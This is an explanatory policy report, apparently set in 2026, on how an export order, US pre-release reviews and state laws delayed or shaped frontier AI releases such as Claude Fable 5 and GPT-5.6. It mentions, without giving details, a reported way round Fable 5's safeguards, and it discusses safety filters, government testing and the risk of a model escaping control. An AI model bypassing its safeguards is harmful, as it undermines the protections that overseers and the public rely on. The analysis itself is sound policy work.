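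The problem was even harder for products built on the API, where a request may not identify the person behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the restriction could extend to internal tools and automated agents that pass on a foreign employee's requests. An American software company might then have had to check the nationality of its staff, contractors and users.

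The 26 June letter removed the need for these checks by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Until then, the order may have kept some of the company's researchers away from the models while their colleagues tried to fix the problem that had prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) had pointed out this risk three days after the order.

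### From Anthropic to the cloud platforms and products

Fable 5's withdrawal spread to other companies' services almost as fast as its release had. On 9 June, its first day, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all offered it on their cloud platforms, and GitHub had begun adding it to Copilot.

Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page about three and a half hours after receiving the letter, according to the times in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026). Amazon posted a notice 36 minutes later. According to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot the same day and told users that the other Claude models still worked.

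The outage also affected Netlify, a web-hosting company that runs a gateway passing its customers' requests on to AI models. About 11 hours after the letter, Netlify posted a notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although the model was still offline. Measuring the interruption from that notice would therefore give two days instead of 19.

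| Service | Withdrawal | First dated evidence of return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June | 1 July, by 2:50 am Eastern time |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Vercel's AI gateway | 12 June | 1 July |

The time for Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, comes from *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a test by the Japanese cloud company Classmethod. The model answered a request sent through Amazon's US route, but requests through the worldwide route failed, and the test could not establish why. Amazon now listed the model in five regions instead of two, but the list no longer included Stockholm, one of the original two. A customer whose software called the model through Stockholm might therefore have had to change its settings to use Fable 5 again. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot in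 a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces.

The model's withdrawal from Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and its return to them, are harder to date. Anthropic promised to restore the model there "as quickly as possible". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch on 9 June but neither the withdrawal nor the return. Microsoft announced the launch on its Foundry platform the same day, and the announcement has no later update.

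### What customers lost

Unlike a delay, withdrawing a model can break products that already use it. The product maker has to find every place where its software calls the model, choose a substitute, test it and perhaps switch back later.

The short time on sale limited the damage. GitHub was still rolling Fable 5 out gradually, and business administrators had to turn it on themselves. AWS was still opening access to customer accounts, and customers had to accept Anthropic's data-retention terms first. A bank or hospital that needed weeks to test the model is unlikely to have relied on it by 12 June. Early adopters and firms whose software moved to the newest model automatically were more exposed.

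The switch was easy for at least one small firm. In *Your AI Model Can Vanish Overnight. Build For That*, Meyer (2026) describes asking a tool to do a routine task and being told that the model might not exist. He switched to Claude Opus 4.8 and kept working. He advises building software so that losing a model delays work by only an hour.

A regulated business may need more than an hour to switch models. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer commitments, data restrictions and validation procedures before sending work to another model. It also told them to look for less obvious connections to Fable 5, such as a sales platform or test system that still pointed to it. Companies were also advised to record when access stopped and which model replaced Fable 5.

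The most serious documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its development team included Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. In its complaint, Legion described Fable 5 as integral to building and operating its platform and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

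Legion had good reason to describe the harm in strong terms, since it planned to ask the court for an urgent order. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available, so it is hard to see how the loss could have threatened the company's existence. Legion also argued that it was permanently losing ground to competitors, but those that used Fable 5 had lost access too, so any disadvantage would have been mainly against firms that used other developers' models. The lawsuit is better evidence that the order interrupted Legion's work than of how much harm the interruption did.

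The order also cut off the UK government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time and might have helped to judge their safeguards.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the controls were necessary. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

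Rozenshtein summarises the administration's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. He claimed the flaw could help make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and said officials had provided only verbal evidence of it. The two accounts can both be true, because officials may have asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic may have thought their evidence too weak to justify one.

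Anthropic later tested weaker models on what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report and found that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. All eight models it tried on the report's most advanced result could match it, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep these abilities from foreign attackers, who could still use Kimi.

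These results come from Anthropic, which wanted its model back online, but other researchers could check them because the models were publicly available. The results address only part of the government's concern, because any method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might also give users access to some of Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic replied that the reported method had given access only to low-risk work that its filters block as a precaution, and to none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos.

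Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to defend on technical grounds, although the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). Others suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the reason for the order was purely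 technical.

Anthropic's publicity may have made the order easier to justify. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic objected to the standard the government applied, not to its having the power to stop an unsafe release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, based on outside assessments and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The company argued that if one narrow way round the safeguards were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one, because every known safeguard has such gaps. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly criticises the government for having no standard way to assess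 such problems and no proportionate remedies for them.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. It had never used one to cover every foreign national before.

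The letter cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, in the Export Administration Regulations, covers exports that could support military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

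The first provision fits the order poorly. It applies to a defined set of countries, so it doesn't explain why people in Britain or Canada lost access, and the letter named no military-intelligence use. The second requires interagency review and public notice before the government identifies a technology for control. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

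Whether using Fable 5 involves an export depends on what the law counts as the technology. US export rules cover goods and technology that leave the country, as well as "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the model stays on a server.

| Possible export | Argument for | Problem |
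|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | They are the technology itself | Users never receive them |
| Individual answers | Some could contain information needed to make or use a controlled item | Most don't, and the letter named no such item |
| Access to the running model | Users could copy its abilities through distillation | The rules have not usually treated remote use as an export |

The parameters are the clearest case, but controlling them alone would have affected some of Anthropic's employees and none of its ordinary customers. The government therefore needs one of the other two arguments to justify the order that took Fable 5 offline.

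The argument about the model's answers is plausible only for a narrow set of them. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify, which could support a ban on answers of that kind. To justify banning all foreign use, including a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, which is the subject of the technical dispute.

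The argument about access looks weaker. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered remote use.

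The government could reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as possessing it. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Skilled engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because distillation may be much more practical than recovering source code.

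Rozenshtein thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, whereas the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. No court has settled the matter. Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The department could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and customers would again have to stop using a model before they knew whether the order was lawful.

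### What changed when Fable 5 returned

Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety filter aimed at the method in Amazon's report. The filter blocks that method in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the method may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the filter would stop a different method.

The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic sold Fable 5 largely for long coding tasks, so the makers of coding tools were probably affected most. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the software platform Vercel that the model was the same as before but its filters had changed. She advised them to name fallback models for requests that Anthropic blocked. A product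 maker that had tested its software between 9 and 12 June would have needed to repeat at least some of those tests.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before general release. It promised to assign staff to help with the tests, provide computing power, and quickly tell the government about any serious way to bypass the safeguards.

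With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for judging how serious such a discovery is. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find the method.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the method in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might still have disagreed about the second. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about something more specific than whether the safeguards had failed.

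But the scale would not limit the government's power. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations. Early testing may help product makers more, because officials could raise a concern before anyone had built on the model. It could also delay later releases if the government starts its tests only after Anthropic finishes its own.

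## GPT-5.6 and United States government review before release

In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies and made everyone else wait another 13 days, because the US government had asked it to. No law required the wait. The government has since agreed on a regular review process with the largest developers but has not published the terms, so it is hard to tell how long later reviews took, or whether some took place.

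### How the review works

The government could already test some models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute and has had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older partnerships continued under updated terms.

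By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weak safeguards or none, so it can measure what a model can do on requests the public version would refuse. CAISI can also run tests in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. NIST's announcement does not mention a minimum length for a test or a power to stop a release.

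On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up two things:

- a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model";
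- a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and choose "trusted partners" for early access together with the government.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

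Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model may then stay with those partners, so a developer could comply with the order and still take much longer than 30 days to reach ordinary customers.

### Thirteen days with about 20 customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it did not expect the government to approve each customer or to allow only about 20 customers at first.

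| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI starts previewing GPT-5.6 with the government | About −30 |
| 26 June | About 20 companies get access | 0 |
| 7 July | Axios reports the government's go-ahead; OpenAI announces a date | 11 |
| 9 July | General release | 13 |

The accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it just sent their names. Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman's description fits Axios' account better than the public statement does, and he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

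CAISI ran the government's tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, a source told Axios. Neither side has publicly described the tests or their results in detail.

OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate customers could still work normally. One filter could pause an answer partway through while a larger model reviewed the conversation, so a false alarm could slow a product down even when the customer eventually got the answer. Outside testers kept looking for ways around the safeguards.

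Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. It is unclear whether he meant changes to the model, the filters or the release plan. If the model or filters changed, the companies in the preview would have had to repeat some of their own tests.

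The government had some reason to examine GPT-5.6 closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework.

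### Who had to wait

The preview covered only the API and Codex, so nobody could use GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named any of the approved customers by 27 June. A product maker outside the group could not easily find out whether its competitors had been approved.

At least one product maker that tested Sol early seems to have lost access and been left out of the preview. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, praised Sol's ability to operate a computer and wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" once his company could no longer use it. He did not say when that happened, but it was probably when access was limited to an approved list.

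The wait also applied to the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April, at half the price. Customers waiting for Terra could therefore use GPT-5.5 with little loss of quality, and the delay mostly meant higher bills. If a firm spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 (an invented figure) and could do the same work with Terra for $5,000, waiting thirteen days would cost it $65,000. The government may still have had a reason to include the smaller models, since OpenAI reported that all three models did much better at hacking tasks when given more time to reason.

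OpenAI cooperated with the process but objected to it. The company said such government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the defenders who needed them to fix security flaws. OpenAI agreed to this preview because it saw this as the best route to a general release within weeks and wanted to help the administration design a process that developers could use repeatedly.

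The request probably delayed the models by no more than about thirteen days after 26 June. OpenAI said it was releasing Sol in phases partly because it was unsure how people might misuse the model, so it might have chosen a shorter preview even without the request. The last two days also came after the reported go-ahead. The effect of the month of government previews before the launch is harder to judge. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards, and if that work overlapped with the previews, they may not have delayed the release.

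### The framework the government did not publish

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to present the framework that the June order called for. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

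| Question | Reported answer |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| How long? | Up to 30 days before release |
| Which version? | One as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Who can use it meanwhile? | Few people, in a high-security setting that logs access; even the developer's staff face limits |
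| Open-weight models? | Apparently left out |

A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer may struggle to apply the first row of the table to its own model.

Asking for a launch-ready model lets officials test nearly the same model that customers will get. It also makes delays more likely, because the review doesn't start until the developer's final training and safety tests are nearly done. A review of an early version could overlap with that work.

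The limits on access could affect product makers more. If early testers cannot use the model during a 30-day review, a coding tool that needs ten days of preparation will be ready on day 40. With access from the start, its maker could launch on day 30.

The exclusion of open-weight models has divided the companies that make them. Some people think it helps developers who are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obligations. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Both could happen, since a bank may value a government review that a small start-up would ignore.

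The exclusion of open-weight models is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, which makes the period before release the best time to find a problem. However, the models that worry US officials most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. Including open-weight models might therefore have mainly burdened American developers.

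Smaller developers also complained that only a handful of companies were involved. On 9 September, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could let those companies entrench their models and shape the rules in their own favour. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, so the complaint did not come only from people who want stricter regulation.

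### The Accord on Super Intelligence

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It concerns how the companies supervise themselves, unlike the August framework, which concerns the government's access to models.

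The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
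| End of January 2027 | Bring a minimum standard for those controls into effect, and try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Each company also sets its own standards, so one company's minimum could be much lower than another's.

None of these commitments requires a developer to wait before releasing a model. The controls could still affect products, because the White House wants them to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An agent with wide access to customers' computers might ask for permission more often or refuse some tasks after it switches to a new version of its model. The White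 House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it required an audit before each release, the auditor's schedule could also delay new models.

### Review times since GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to organisations in Daybreak Access, one of its restricted programmes. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* also includes Amazon's cloud customers in this second group.

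The table includes Astra and several other releases from that month. The date for GPT-6 Sol and Luna is the day OpenAI added them to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so they may have been released slightly earlier or later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September in the post *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) describes who got it first.

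| Model | Limited release | Wider release | Length of government review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days, after about a month of previews |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned for the following days | Not known |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None reported | About 22 September | Not known |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | None reported | Late September | Not known |
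| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to a small cyber-defence group | Planned for later, including AI Ultra subscribers | Not known |

Astra seems a likely candidate for review because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. This rating means that, with suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model does not mention a government review, but this is weak evidence that none took place, since the companies' agreements with the government may keep such details confidential.

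The dates allow time for a full 30-day government review. If it ended on 3 September, it would have begun on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework. CAISI could also have started earlier under its own agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had already slowed the release to do more safety testing, so if the government tested Astra at the same time, its review may have added no delay.

Astra's limited release was also meant to last only days, although OpenAI rated it more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. The government may have become faster or done more of its work before the launch, out of public view. Google chose cyber defenders as Argon's first users, which resembles the order's plan for trusted partners, but developers had released models that way before the order existed, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

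### Whether developers can refuse

The White House says the review is voluntary. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that releases were entirely up to the companies. The order contains no penalty for not taking part, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it when Trump signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

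A company that refused might still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early help from federal cybersecurity programmes or being chosen as a trusted partner, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, points out that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard once most of an industry joins, so a company that stays out may have to explain why.

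The Commerce Department's export-control powers were a more immediate threat. When OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, the department's order against Anthropic had kept Claude Fable 5 offline for two weeks. Section 3(c) of the June order would not have protected OpenAI from a similar restriction. It only prevents officials from reading that section as authority for a licensing system, and section 5 leaves each agency's existing legal powers intact. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer could still challenge an export restriction under other laws, but its model might be offline in the meantime.

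There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and they may not have needed to. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the process but still accepted a list of about 20 customers for a flagship product, most likely because it expected refusal to harm it more than a short delay would. So although the review was legally voluntary, a developer with a similar model could not have refused it safely in June.

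Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticized how officials were choosing who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". A formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, but companies that were not at the August meeting have no public version of any of these.

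The American review process is formally optional, but it delayed GPT-5.6 by up to 13 days in every market. That included the EU, where the AI Act is compulsory but does not require approval before release.

### What a secret threshold means for a product launch

Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the classified threshold. Developers can ask the government under the framework, but product makers have to rely on what the developer is willing and allowed to tell them. Levi and colleagues advise customers waiting for new frontier models to prepare for delays.

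Suppose a firm plans to launch a feature built on a model due for release on 1 March. If the model turns out to be covered, its developer gives the government 30 days and then limits the model to trusted partners for 13 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so the public release moves to 13 April. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance of this, the average delay is about 21 days, but that average is of little help in planning because the model will arrive either on time or six weeks late.

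The firm could avoid the problem by building the feature on a model that is already available and switching later. That works if the new model is only somewhat better. If the feature depends on something only the new model can do, the firm should avoid promising customers a date until the developer confirms the release date. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's customers knew from 26 June only that the release would come within weeks, and they learned the exact date less than two days beforehand.

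Some firms may get earlier access as trusted partners, but the selection criteria are not public. The order links early access to the security of critical infrastructure, so a power company's security supplier is probably more likely to get it than the maker of a writing app. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital could therefore get a covered model to defend its network before its clinical software vendor can build on the same model.

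There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If they use real, unfixed flaws, publishing them would help attackers. Publishing them might also reveal what the NSA can do and which kinds of attack worry it most. Developers could train on published questions, which would make the results less reliable, or adjust a model to score just below a known threshold and avoid review.

These arguments apply much less to the procedure. An attacker would gain little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how the government chooses trusted partners or what happens when officials find a problem. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might need to keep some parts of the framework confidential, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and operational details. Even if the exact threshold stayed secret, a public maximum for the whole wait, including the time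 with trusted partners, would let product makers plan for the latest date the model could arrive.

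## State laws and the delays developers impose on themselves

California and New York have each passed a law that mainly requires frontier developers to publish safety rules, describe their models and report serious incidents. Neither law makes a developer wait for permission before releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work on new models in late 2026, but neither said a law had required it.

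### What the two laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it lacked detail. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website replaces the RAISE Act's whole article, so older descriptions of the act may be wrong.

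AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the definitions in the New York law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the penalties in both states.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
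| Large frontier developer | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must establish and publish one |
| Report on each new frontier model | Due by the day of release | Transparency reports required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
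| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The final law also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A medical chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose is outside this definition.

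### How a company's own standard becomes binding

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer set its own standard for how safe a model has to be. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework containing that standard. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews that decision and those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.

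Suppose a company's framework says it won't release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past its filters. If the company released the model without those tests, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million under California's SB 53. It would also break the law if it made a materially misleading statement about whether it had followed the framework.

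The company can still change its standard. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Read literally, this lets a company relax its standard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The report due at release would probably reveal the change, because it must summarise the steps the company took to meet its framework.

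The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that must have a framework, whereas the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is at least 3% of revenue. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the penalty does.

This arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the law caused a delay. If a model falls short of the framework, its developer has to fix the model or change the framework before release, and might tell customers only that the model isn't ready.

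### What product makers can learn from the reports

Every frontier developer must state a new model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, so companies that already publish system cards have little extra paperwork before a release.

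The Milan recruitment firm could learn from such a report whether a model supports Italian and whether the developer allows its use in hiring. It wouldn't necessarily learn whether the model ranks men and women differently, because biased hiring isn't a catastrophic risk. A hospital would have the same problem with errors in clinical notes. The documents the EU requires for product makers contain more technical detail, but California's reports are public, so a firm can compare suppliers before it chooses one.

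The reports may be most useful to product makers as a warning that a model has changed. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a change is substantial. A product maker could repeat all its tests whenever a new report appears, but it would still need some routine tests because smaller updates could also affect its product.

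Under SB 53, giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A coding company that tests a model for its developer may therefore have to start work on its own product without the developer's report, which isn't due until the model is deployed.

Firms that fine-tune someone else's model are very unlikely to become frontier developers under SB 53, because they would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. The Milan firm's hypothetical training run used 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/14,000 of that threshold.

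### Models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the threshold in both laws. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

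According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes training done after the main run. SB 53 also counts that training, so its figure and Anthropic's are comparable.

Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, but revenue alone doesn't bring a company under SB 53. The company must first be a frontier developer, which means it has trained a model above the threshold or has started training one that it intends to take above it. The revenue test then decides whether it has the extra duties of a large developer. These invented companies show how the tests combine:

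| Company | Revenue | Models | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | All below 10²⁶ | None as a frontier developer |
| B | $20 billion | One above 10²⁶, and a more capable one below it | Framework, and a report on the first model only |
| C | $100 million | One above 10²⁶ | Basic report, but no framework |

Anthropic is probably in company B's position. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. That is a guess, but a single model above the threshold would make Anthropic a large frontier developer. If none of its existing models is above it, Anthropic could still come under the law when it starts its next large training run.

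The duties to publish reports and follow a framework apply only to models above the compute threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for other models too, so its customers may not notice a difference. But developers don't have to state in the reports how much compute a model used, and they usually keep that figure secret, so a product maker can't easily tell whether a safety promise about a particular model is legally binding or voluntary.

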